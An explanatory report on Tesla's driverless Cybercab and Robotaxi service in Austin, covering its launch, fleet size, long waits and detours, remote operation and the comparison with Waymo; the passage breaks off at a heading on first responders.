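# Tesla's driverless Cybercab service in Austin: launch, early failures, expansion and comparison with Waymo

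## What are the Cybercab and Tesla's Robotaxi service?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car from Tesla, the American carmaker led by Elon Musk. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so software has to drive it. Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service. Customers order a ride in a phone app, much as with Uber, and a self-driving Tesla picks them up. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with Model Ys, Tesla's best-selling SUV, and the first Cybercabs joined it on 3 September 2026.

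Musk first showed the Cybercab in October 2024, at an event on a film studio lot near Los Angeles. He said it could cost less than $30,000 and would "probably" go into production in 2026. The presentation lasted under 23 minutes, and Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons* criticized it that week for offering no detail on the business case. Musk also said little about regulation or whether Tesla would own and run the cars itself. Tesla's shares fell by as much as 10 percent the next day.

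Michigan Public (2026) reported in January 2026 that Tesla planned to replace the older models in its taxi service with the Cybercab. Musk told investors that month that he expected Tesla to eventually make far more Cybercabs than all its other vehicles combined.

### Who is watching the road

Most disputes about the Robotaxi service concern who is supervising the car, and from where. The software Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, driver assistance. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when it errs. A car with a safety monitor also drives itself, but a Tesla employee on board can stop it or take over. A driverless car has no driver or monitor aboard.

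Tesla calls its driverless cars "unsupervised", which is a little misleading because its staff still watch them remotely. Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) objected to the term for that reason.

Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of the levels matter here, and in Stratechery's wording they come to roughly this:

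- Level 2: the software steers and controls the speed, and a human must supervise it constantly.
- Level 4: the car drives itself under pre-defined conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take control.
- Level 5: the car drives itself under all conditions.

FSD in a customer's own car is Level 2. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area is also Level 2, with a human driver behind the wheel, and Tesla lacks the approvals for a higher level of automation there. A driverless Tesla that stays inside a mapped service area fits the description of Level 4. Cars with safety monitors are harder to classify, because Tesla uses the monitors when it is not yet sure that the cars can operate without them.

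Musk has aimed higher than Level 4. Before the Austin launch, he described Tesla's technology as a general solution that would work anywhere. Stratechery argued that his vision needs Level 5 and a very cheap car, which is one reason Tesla relies on cameras and leaves out lidar, the costly laser sensor that Waymo uses.

That rival is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo began offering driverless rides around Phoenix in late 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). It maps each city in fine detail and tests there at length before opening its service. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metro areas. Electrek reported 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities by the end of March. Four of its cities are in Texas: Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.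 In Austin, riders book Waymo's cars through the Uber app. Waymo had about 200 vehicles in the city in February, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), and more than 250 by May.

### The service before the Cybercab

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla launched its Robotaxi service on 22 June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars in a limited part of Austin, charging a flat fee of $4.20, with an employee in the passenger seat and more staff watching remotely. Most of the first riders were Tesla-friendly influencers the company had invited. Riders showed identification to the employee and pressed a "start ride" button, and the car also had buttons to make it pull over or stop in its lane, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*.

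Tesla published no figures for that day, but the head of the program posted a photograph of the control room, and Fortune (2025) read a count of 112 rides and 499 miles off one of the screens. The service had opened two hours late, and even some of these sympathetic riders mentioned long waits and distant pickup points. Both complaints came up repeatedly over the next fourteen months.

Musk's forecasts far exceeded this. In July 2025 he said that about half the US population would probably have access to the service by the end of the year, and in October he promised at least 500 cars in the Austin area by the same date. The actual number in Austin was about 42, nearly all with monitors. Tesla expanded the Austin service area from 20 square miles to about 245 by March 2026, but the fleet there stayed at around 40 cars. Density fell from roughly one car for every two square miles at launch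 to one for every six, which probably explains a good part of the waiting.

Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Musk announced them on X, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, added that "a few" cars would run this way at first and that the share would rise. Within a day, a rider's video showed other cars following the taxi, and Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, concluded that Tesla had moved its monitors into chase cars. On an earnings call on 28 January, transcribed by MarketBeat (2026), Musk said that Tesla had picked the paid rides more or less at random and had stopped using chase cars about a day earlier.

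Tesla did not say how many cars "a few" meant. Observers put the number at two out of roughly 45, according to Molla's *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin*. David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, traveled to Austin to find a car without a monitor, but all 42 of his rides had one aboard, Electrek (2026) reported.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if two cars in 45 were driverless and the app assigned cars at random, a rider would still have about a 15 percent chance of getting 42 monitored cars in a row. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took 15 rides some weeks later, and two were driverless.

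Other counts came from Robotaxi Tracker, an outside group that follows the fleet. By the time of Molla's article, more than a month after the announcement, it had identified eight driverless Teslas in Austin, only one of which anyone had seen in the past week. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* used the group's data to report that at least four of the eight had not been seen for 30 days. These counts miss any car that nobody reports, so the true numbers may be higher. Still, they all indicate that the driverless rides were real but very few, and that the dramatic monthly increase Musk had told investors to expect did not come that winter.

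Tesla expanded its Robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston on Saturday 18 April 2026. Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) describes videos Tesla posted of Model Ys in both cities with nobody in the front seats. Tesla gave no fleet size, but Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reports that Houston had two cars, serving about 24 square miles of suburbs nearly 14 miles from downtown. The Dallas service area was about as large and included downtown. In Austin, about a dozen of more than 40 cars were driverless by then. Around May, Carscoops put the number of driverless cars nationwide at 20.

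People could only guess at the size of Tesla's overall fleet until 28 May, when new Texas rules required operators to tell the state how many automated vehicles they run. Tesla had registered 42 and Waymo 577, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

### Long waits and stalled rides

With so few cars, riders couldn't count on getting one. In the most systematic test, a Reuters reporter in Austin checked the app eight times a day, from morning to evening, for three weeks in April 2026. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks, and no car was available in 27 percent of them, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026).

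A reporter in Dallas tried to get from a university campus to City Hall, about five miles away. Uber offered a 22-minute ride after an 8-minute wait. The Tesla app took 36 minutes to find a car, which was then 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway, spent nearly 35 minutes on surface streets and stopped at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent told the reporter that the area was restricted, although it was inside Tesla's published service map. On another Dallas ride, the car failed four times to make the same left turn, opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs, and kept circling the block. It made the turn soon after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant.

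In June, Bloomberg published its own investigation, Kara Carlson's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), which Insurance Journal reprinted. It found that waits often stretched to 30 minutes, even in Austin, and that about one ride in three had a monitor aboard. According to Landymore's summary of the findings in *Tesla's Robotaxis Are a Complete Disaster*, the app often refused bookings at busy times, and cars picked people up and dropped them off in odd places, including an alley. One rider ended up a quarter of a mile from the destination even with a monitor in the car.

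Reuters had measured similar waits in April, and its reporter had experienced similar stray drop-offs in Dallas. The share of rides with a monitor had fallen a long way since Jefferies found one on 13 out of 15 rides, but the service had not yet become much easier to use.

Carlson also had a new count from the state register, which listed 59 cars in three Texas cities. Musk has said that Tesla is "paranoid about safety" and is growing slowly so that nobody gets hurt. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated driving and teaches law at the University of South Carolina, told Bloomberg that a company as confident as Tesla would not run so few cars if it trusted its technology. The two explanations overlap, because a company that was sure of its software would have less need for caution. They differ on whether Tesla had nearly solved the problem, which can't be determined from the number of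 cars.

At the time, Jefferies found Tesla's service cheaper than Waymo or an ordinary Uber in the same area, but with longer waits and longer trips.

By July Tesla had also reached Florida, often serving only the outlying parts of a city. Paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles, all but 380,000 of them with a monitor aboard. On the 22 July earnings call, analysts asked why the rollout was slow, and Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, pointed to regulations that differ from city to city. *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (Reuters, 2026) contrasted this with Musk's earlier talk of a system that works anywhere. The contrast is only partly fair, because Tesla would still need permission to carry passengers in each city even if its software could drive in all of them. But regulation does not explain the waits in Austin, where Tesla already had permission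 and a year's practice.

Complaints continued through the summer, and some of the loudest now came from Tesla's own supporters. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride*, collected reports of botched pickups and drop-offs in Texas from repeat Tesla owners and brand ambassadors, including one rider who was left three miles from his destination.

On the same day, 24 August, Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that Tesla had 20 to 30 driverless cars operating at any given moment across all its markets. The estimate was based on Electrek's reporting and independent trackers. It does not contradict the 59 cars on the Texas register in June, because the register also included parked cars and cars with monitors. Lambert is a persistent critic of the service, but Tesla gave no driverless count of its own in the spring,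 saying only that the number in Austin was increasing.

Low-volume production of the Cybercab began in April, Molla reported, and by 1 July Tesla was testing the car in Austin, according to *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026). The Cybercab joined the Model Ys in service on 3 September, using the same FSD software.

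## How does a Cybercab drive itself, and when do people step in?

To start a trip, the rider enters a destination inside the service area in the Robotaxi app. Tesla assigns a car, and navigation software chooses the roads. A poor route can spoil a ride even if the car drives well. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (2026), Lambert reported that a trip that should have taken 10 minutes took 70 in September because the Cybercab could not use Austin's highways.

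### From camera images to steering

A neural network drives the Cybercab. Engineers train this kind of program on examples instead of writing rules for it. The network turns images from cameras around the car into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers call this "end-to-end" driving because one trained system handles everything between the raw images and the controls.

Early self-driving cars used separate models for different tasks. Waymo's had one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Engineers could check each model separately. Training adjusts all of an end-to-end system at once, so it can learn habits that nobody thought to write down, such as how far to creep forward at a blind corner. But when the car makes a mistake, it is hard to find out why.

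Tesla trains FSD on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible for them (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Roughly, Tesla feeds the network video from these drives and adjusts it until its output resembles what a good driver did in the same situation.

The network plans a short path ahead and keeps revising it as new images arrive. Tesla owners can now see some of this on their screens. Tesla began releasing FSD V15 in North America on 21 November, and its driving model draws the car's surroundings and planned movements in real time, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of Tesla's shareholder meeting. A driver can check whether a cyclist appears in the picture but can't tell from it why the car braked.

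At the end of the trip, the car has to find somewhere to stop near the address, and the service has struggled with this from the start. Potter reports in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that Clarkson, a British broadcaster, complained that his Cybercab kept driving after it reached his destination.

The car does all this with a computer called HW4 or AI4. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026), a robotics newsletter post from the day before the launch, calls the computer brand-new, but Tesla has put the same generation in Model Ys since 2023. Paxton also mentions upgraded cameras and what looks like an antenna for Starlink, the satellite internet service from Musk's company SpaceX. The antenna could carry data uploads and remote interventions, though this is Paxton's reading and not a Tesla specification.

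The other differences from a Model Y are mostly mechanical. For example, the Cybercab is Tesla's first front-wheel-drive car, as The Autopian found in Tesla's guide for emergency crews. Like the Model Y, it has neither lidar nor radar. Cybercabs now on the road use Tesla's AI4 chip. Tesla expects to mass-produce a new chip, AI5, which has roughly ten times the computing power, from about the second quarter of 2027.

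### What happens when a car gets stuck

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving companies how their remote staff work. Most of them, but not Tesla, ruled out remote driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said its staff can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

In Tesla's letter to Markey, dated 26 March, the company described several stages of help:

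- The driving software or the rider asks for help. The request joins a queue, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to an operator. Operators cannot connect to any car they like.
- If the rider asked, the operator talks to them over two-way audio. If the software asked, the operator can give it advice, change the car's path or destination, lock or unlock the doors, restart a system, or nudge the car a short distance forward or back.
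- If none of this works, the operator can drive the car directly. The takeover can happen only at 2 mph or less, and the car then goes no faster than 10 mph.

Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. Either way, an operator can't take control of a Tesla in moving traffic to prevent a crash, so the remote staff act more as a help desk than as a replacement for the safety monitor.

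Delay probably explains the low speed limits. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command also takes time to reach the car. Tesla gave Markey no figures for this delay, but Waymo reported that its own is typically 150 milliseconds each way for its American staff. If Tesla's is similar, the round trip takes 0.3 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 4.5 feet at 10 mph and 13 feet at 30 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time.

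The letter predates the Cybercab service, so it describes Model Ys. Ecarma (2026) wrote in *Tesla's "autonomous" era begins (with humans)* during launch week that Cybercabs appeared to rely on the same remote operators. Musk confirmed the main point three months later.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Elon Musk explained why the company had been slow to sell Cybercabs to the public. He said that without a steering wheel or pedals, a person cannot easily take over and free a stuck car. Tesla's staff therefore connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Musk added that it would be dangerous to open this remote control to everyone on the internet.

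Pappas (2026), in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) also reported that Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely. Private owners will need a different tool to move theirs. In *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, Levin quotes Musk as saying of that tool, "We actually haven't finished the software." Musk expected it within a week or two.

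In March Tesla had called direct remote driving a last resort for "rare cases", but Musk made it sound like the usual way to free a stuck Cybercab. Both can be true if the cars seldom get stuck, but Tesla has not published how often they do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to tell him how often their staff step in. Markey has criticized Tesla's marketing for years, and his office found Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's operators can drive the cars. That concern seems fair, because a car that needs a remote driver once in 10,000 trips is very different from one that needs one every day.

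Tesla also did not tell Markey what a car does if it loses its connection, only that the system checks the quality of the link before it accepts remote commands. The driving software runs on the car's own computer, so a moving car should still be able to drive itself if the link drops. Losing the connection matters much more if the car is already stuck. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so someone can't climb in and drive it away as they could with a Model Y.

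People can also move the car with a virtual joystick on its touchscreen. Two riders found it in September, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. One of them, the Tesla enthusiast David Moss, thought the car was in a mode for manual help at charging stations. Tesla evidently didn't mean passengers to use the joystick.

### How Waymo's remote staff work

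Waymo's remote staff answer questions and do not drive. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle across the lane, it can send a request to an agent, who might suggest a path around it. The software checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can reject it. Waymo wrote in its 17 February letter to Markey that the exchange takes seconds and that the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

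Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been parked. Half of the agents worked in the Philippines. Markey's office criticized this because those agents did not need US driver's licenses and their connections were slower, at 250 milliseconds each way. Tesla's operators all work in Austin or Palo Alto, California, and hold US licenses, but Tesla did not disclose how many it has.

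If a Waymo car loses its connection, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to roll onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Keeping the software in charge reduces the danger from delay, because the car can ignore outdated advice. But the software can also fail to reject advice that is wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

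Tesla's remote operators can drive a blocked car out of the way, which may clear a road sooner than sending a worker to it. But they depend on the data link and the car's cameras, and dirt on a lens can obscure the view for both the software and the operator.

### Are cameras enough?

About a week before the Cybercab launch, Waymo criticized the camera-only approach in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The post did not name Tesla but was obviously aimed at it. "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough," Waymo wrote. Its cars also use lidar, which measures the shape of the surroundings, and radar, which tracks how fast things are moving.

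Waymo claimed that its 200 million driverless miles had made the answer clear. Its cars had all three kinds of sensor, so those miles are good evidence that the combination works, but we can't learn from them alone how the same cars would have done with only cameras.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all the sensors working together than with one or more removed. This is a more relevant comparison, but he gave no figures, and better visibility may not mean many fewer crashes. Waymo also has an interest in the answer, since it has spent more than 15 years building its system.

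How much the extra sensors help depends on the conditions. In general terms, the three compare like this:

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depend on headlights and street lighting | Works well, because it supplies its own light | Works well |
| Low sun | Glare can wash out part of the image | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
| Heavy rain or fog | Lose contrast and range | Loses range, because droplets scatter the laser pulses | Mostly unaffected |
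| Dirt on the sensor | Blurs or blocks the view | Weakens or blocks the signal | A thin layer does little harm |

Waymo has a good argument for lidar at night, because lidar needs no outside light. It can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, who is hard for both cameras and human eyes to see. Cameras can clearly still do a lot in the dark, since people manage to drive at night using only their eyes.

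Glare is a known problem for Tesla. In October 2024, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, including sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The cars belonged to customers and ran older software, and four crashes are too few to establish a rate.

In rain and fog, the case for radar is stronger than the case for lidar. Waymo credits radar, not lidar, with getting through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. This weakens Tesla's argument about cost, because radar is cheap enough that many ordinary cars use it for cruise control. Tesla removed radar from the Model Y in 2021.

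How much a blocked lens matters depends partly on how many sensors a car has and where they sit. Another camera with an overlapping view or a different type of sensor can help, unless the same splash of mud has covered it too. The driver of a customer's Tesla can take over and later wipe the lens, but a Cybercab passenger can't take over and may not notice the dirt.

Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which reading to use when they conflict. That is a real engineering problem, but conflicting readings can also reveal an error. Clarkson's Cybercab reportedly braked hard for obstacles that were not there. A lidar return showing an empty road might have prevented this if the cause was misread camera images, but it would have made no difference if the fault was in the planning.

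Rates of crashes and remote rescues per mile, broken down by weather and time of day, would help. Neither Waymo's post nor the safety figures Tesla gave its shareholders in December include anything like them.

### The "false summit" and the case for cheap cars

Waymo also warned that a pure end-to-end system is a "black box" whose decisions engineers struggle to understand. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload after a mistake as a chatbot can. Waymo's cars also use large neural networks to drive, but a separate system checks each proposed path against the laws of physics and traffic rules, and can block it.

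In the post, Waymo also called the step from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", meaning that a company may think it is nearly finished when most of the work remains. Waymo reasoned that some problems show up only when the car drives without a person in it, because a human supervisor can correct for them without anyone noticing. If a driver brakes a little early, for example, nobody learns what the software would have done.

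Tesla's history partly supports this. It had years of data from supervised driving when it opened the Austin service, and it still took seven months to offer its first rides without a monitor. But software that grew out of driver assistance now drives Cybercabs with nobody inside who can take over, so Tesla's approach can lead to driverless operation on at least a modest scale. Waymo claimed that this approach can't do so safely, and judging that claim requires the crash record.

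Tesla's main answer is that a car with fewer specialized sensors will be cheaper to build, and that software trained on driving from many places will need less work in each new city. Paxton finds this plausible. He argues that Waymo's cars are almost certainly much more expensive than the Cybercab, and that Tesla can change its hardware and software faster because it designs and makes more of them itself. He also cites Wayve, which takes a similar approach to learned driving and once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. That was a demonstration tour, though, and a taxi service has to work on the same streets every day.

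The cost argument is the stronger of the two. Tesla has priced the Cybercab at $29,990, and leaving out lidar surely helps keep the price down. But this saves less than it used to because lidar prices have fallen a lot, and a cheap car is less of a bargain if it often needs rescuing or has to stop working in bad weather.

The evidence so far does not support the claim that Tesla can spread faster. About 17 months after its launch, the Robotaxi service was running in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the December shareholder meeting. Waymo added eight cities in less than seven months, growing from six in mid-February 2026 to 14 by the start of September. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo had spent years preparing, but its maps and expensive sensors did not stop it from growing quickly.

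Tesla may still speed up its expansion. But when a shareholder asked in December why the service did not cover more ground, Musk replied that Tesla had to expand carefully and make sure the cars could handle any especially dangerous intersection or complicated railroad crossing, 凤凰网 reported. This approach is very different from the general solution he described before the Austin launch, and it sounds much like the local testing Waymo does before opening in a new city.

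## What went wrong in the first month?

Tesla launched the Cybercab service on Thursday 3 September 2026 with a private event in Austin. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Musk promoted it on X with a picture of a giant Cybercab floating above the city's skyline and later with the words "A Storm of Cybercabs". But he skipped the event, and Tesla did not admit journalists or livestream it.

About 400 people attended the launch event, roughly half of them Tesla employees, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Launch Event Begins* (2026), a post on the news blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories. Most of the outside guests were influencers and loyal customers. Some influencers had planned live shows around a livestream that never aired. They instead showed viewers the web page that tracks the number of Tesla robotaxis in Texas, according to The Verge's *The unusually muted Tesla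 Cybercab launch*. Executives spoke for about 15 minutes, and guests could take rides. Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public the following evening.

### What Tesla offered and what it left out

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told the guests that the service was "open to the entire public", according to a Reuters story on GDN Online. Anyone could book through the Robotaxi app, but Cybercabs served only "limited areas of Austin", and riders were not guaranteed one. Xinhua reported in *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) that the app assigned either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on which cars were available and how many people were traveling. The Robotaxi service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to BASENOR's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up*.

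Tesla's executives promised "a first-class experience at coach price" and said fares would rise with demand. Tesla did not say when it would start charging, but a rider paid $20 for a Cybercab trip within the first two weeks.

Passengers got a 22-inch touchscreen for films, music and games. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026) described a Tesla video that said the cars would soon have Starlink satellite internet. This suggests that they were not yet using it at launch, even though Paxton noticed a part that looked like an antenna.

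Tesla did not say how many Cybercabs were in service or when it would take them to other cities. State records give an upper limit of 45, the number of Cybercabs Tesla had registered in Texas by the evening before the launch. Its whole registered fleet there was 420 cars, up from 314 earlier that day, and Waymo had registered 988.

Not all of these cars were driverless. Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 200 driverless Teslas across the service's six cities in Texas and Florida, well below the number registered in Texas alone. Lambert's August estimate suggests that far fewer were operating at any one time.

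### How investors and the press reacted

Tesla's shares rose more than 5 percent on the day of the launch, then lost most of that gain on Friday, falling 4.6 percent within minutes of the market opening. Evercore ISI analyst Chris McNally called the event "light on details". Dan Levy of Barclays was disappointed that Tesla had communicated so little and had given no new growth targets, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026).

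Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion, far more than any other carmaker, and much of that value depended on investors' expectation that driverless taxis would become a huge business. A 15-minute talk with no fleet size or timetable gave them little to judge that by. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) reported that the federal review of the Cybercab also became public on Friday. That news may have added to the selling.

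The press was also unimpressed with the event. Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, compared it to an employee celebration with a short keynote, but credited Tesla with putting the car into service when it said it would. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* doubted that Tesla would catch Waymo. By 15 September, *Tesla's Cybercab Launch Fizzles, Leaving Waymo as the Robotaxi Leader*, on the investment site Insider Monkey, had judged the launch a flop.

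Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla fan who took one of the first public rides, loved the car. He said the cabin was comfortable and spacious, the suspension was soft, and the software drove very smoothly. Other early riders agreed. There is no reason to doubt these accounts, but a few good trips aren't enough to measure how often the cars fail.

### The first complaints

On 5 September, the day after public rides began, a Tesla commentator who posts as Dirty Tesla shared a video of a Cybercab stopped in the middle of a road. He said it should have pulled over, and that he had footage of a second Cybercab stopping the same way, according to BASENOR's *Cybercab Stops Mid-Road in New Incident Video* (2026).

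The video does not show why the car stopped. Even if a passenger had pressed the stop button, the car should have pulled over when it was safe. It may have met something its software could not handle, or been waiting for a remote operator.

Two days later, Whole Mars Catalog, a prominent Tesla commentator on X, complained that waits for a Cybercab were running longer than a seven-minute target. The commentator attributed the delays to high demand and a small fleet, and treated them as temporary. BASENOR's *Cybercab Wait Times and UX* (2026) inferred that seven minutes was Tesla's internal goal. Axios had warned on 4 September that people might have to wait a while, for the same reason.

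The same post included a question about what the app should do when a rider doesn't show up. No-shows matter in a fleet this small because a car waiting for an absent passenger can't pick up anyone else.

### Seventy minutes to the Domain

The most detailed complaint of the month came from a rider who posted on Reddit's r/Austin forum. He had booked a Cybercab from 99 Ranch Market, a supermarket, to the Domain, a shopping and office district. Both are in north Austin, and the trip normally takes about 10 minutes by highway, but his lasted 70 minutes. He wrote that the car "took me on a massive south detour through East Austin".

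Lambert reported the story on 14 September. The title of the rider's post, "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", was a joke, since passengers can end a ride at any time and call another car. The $20 fare was roughly the market rate. But when he booked, the app estimated only the price, not the travel time, so he had no warning of the detour.

Tesla's Robotaxis do not use highways, including MoPac and US-183, two of Austin's main ones. Other riders in the discussion said that the cars also avoid ground-level railroad crossings. These two limits could explain the strange route. The Red Line, a commuter railroad, lay between the car and its destination. The car apparently drove south alongside the tracks until it found a bridge over them in East Austin, and then had to come back north. The rider agreed and said that the car had followed the Red Line "the whole way".

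The highway restriction is well established, but the riders inferred the part about railroad crossings. Their inference is a good one, because the highway restriction can't easily explain a 70-minute ride by itself. A car limited to city streets can still head north, only more slowly. The Reuters reporter's slow ride across Dallas also avoided the expressway, but it took only half as long as the ride to the Domain. Musk also gave the theory some support in December, when he mentioned complicated railroad crossings as something Tesla had to check before expanding.

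Tesla may have good reasons for staying off highways. A car that stops in its lane, like the one in the 5 September video, is a nuisance on a city street but could easily cause a serious crash on a highway, and remote operators can't take over in fast traffic.

The detours also worsen the car shortage. A 70-minute ride occupies a car for as long as seven 10-minute rides, and Tesla had at most 45 Cybercabs in Austin at launch.

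### Isolated incidents or a pattern?

A few viral posts aren't enough to estimate how often Cybercabs fail. If each of the 45 cars had given ten rides a day, they would have completed roughly 12,000 by the end of September. Tesla did not say how many cars were running, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows how small a share of rides the posts could represent. But most failures probably never go viral, and many early riders were fans who wanted the service to succeed.

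The evidence is much stronger for problems that people had already reported with the Model Ys:

- **Long waits.** Reuters and Bloomberg had both documented these by June. The Cybercab complaint came from a supporter of the company and fits what they found.
- **Long detours.** In August, Lambert reported on a Robotaxi ride of 2.3 miles that took 66 minutes. Most people could have walked it faster.
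- **Bad drop-offs.** The Reuters reporter's stray drop-off in Dallas was one of three on separate rides. Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the problems.

Riders in August also complained of cars getting stuck. One said support staff had "manually" driven the car to its destination, which Electrek took as a sign that the service still needed people to finish some rides. What happened is unclear, but remote driving is limited to 10 mph, so the rider may have meant that operators drove only the last stretch or gave the software a new path.

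Driving errors are harder to assess. When BASENOR wrote its post, only one video of a Cybercab stopped in a lane had appeared, along with the claim of a second. Jeremy Clarkson described a similar problem in November in his newspaper column, which Potter summarized. He wrote that his first Cybercab stopped around the corner from his pickup point and stayed there while its onboard assistant told him it was already moving. A Tesla representative told him to cancel and order another car, which he said ran red lights. Clarkson writes partly to entertain, so his account deserves some caution, but it suggests that Cybercabs were getting stuck two months after the launch.

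*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 22 September 2026) reports that passengers of Waymo and of Zoox, Amazon's self-driving taxi company, have also experienced sudden stops and wrong turns. To compare the companies fairly, we would need the number of errors per ride, which these anecdotes can't provide.

### What Tesla could fix

The September complaints had several different causes, and some were much easier to fix than others.

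| Cause | Effect on riders | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by Tesla | Long detours, and Cybercab rides in only some parts of Austin | The highway restriction was still in force in mid-September |
| Too few cars | Long waits | Tesla said it had more than 300 Cybercabs serving Austin by 10 October |
| Driving errors | Cars stopping in traffic | Clarkson reported a stuck car and other errors in November |
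| The car's design | No room for a third passenger, and no ordinary controls if the car gets stuck | Tesla still had to move stuck cars remotely in December |

The shortage of cars was the simplest problem to fix, because Tesla could build more. The fleet grew from 45 to more than 300 Cybercabs in about five weeks, though the effect on waiting times also depended on how many people wanted rides and how large an area the cars had to cover.

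To shorten the ride to the Domain, Tesla had to become confident enough in its software to allow highways, and probably railroad crossings too. Adding more cars would not have made the ride shorter. A simpler change, showing people the expected travel time before they booked, could have made such rides much less annoying.

Tesla can partly work around the two-seat design by sending a Model Y to larger groups, but it is less clear what the company can do for people who use wheelchairs. During the launch, Tesla posted a video of a man in a wheelchair, a person on crutches and a traveler with a suitcase using the Cybercab, and said that it had designed the car "to be a great experience for every rider". The man appears to put his own wheelchair in the trunk, and viewers asked how he then got into the car, according to MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event*. A wheelchair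 user who can stand and walk a few steps might manage this, but others would need help, and there is no driver to provide it.

Tesla can't fix the lack of manual controls with a software update. It can make the cars get stuck less often and help its remote staff free them faster, but a Cybercab stuck in the wrong place was still one of the main worries for Austin's firefighters.

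## How do first responders handle a car with no steering wheel?

First responders usually start by calling Tesla. If an ordinary car blocks the road, a firefighter can put it in neutral, steer and push. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, and it may still be able to drive off by itself. Crews therefore want Tesla's staff to switch off the self-driving software, and often to move the car.

### Training in Austin

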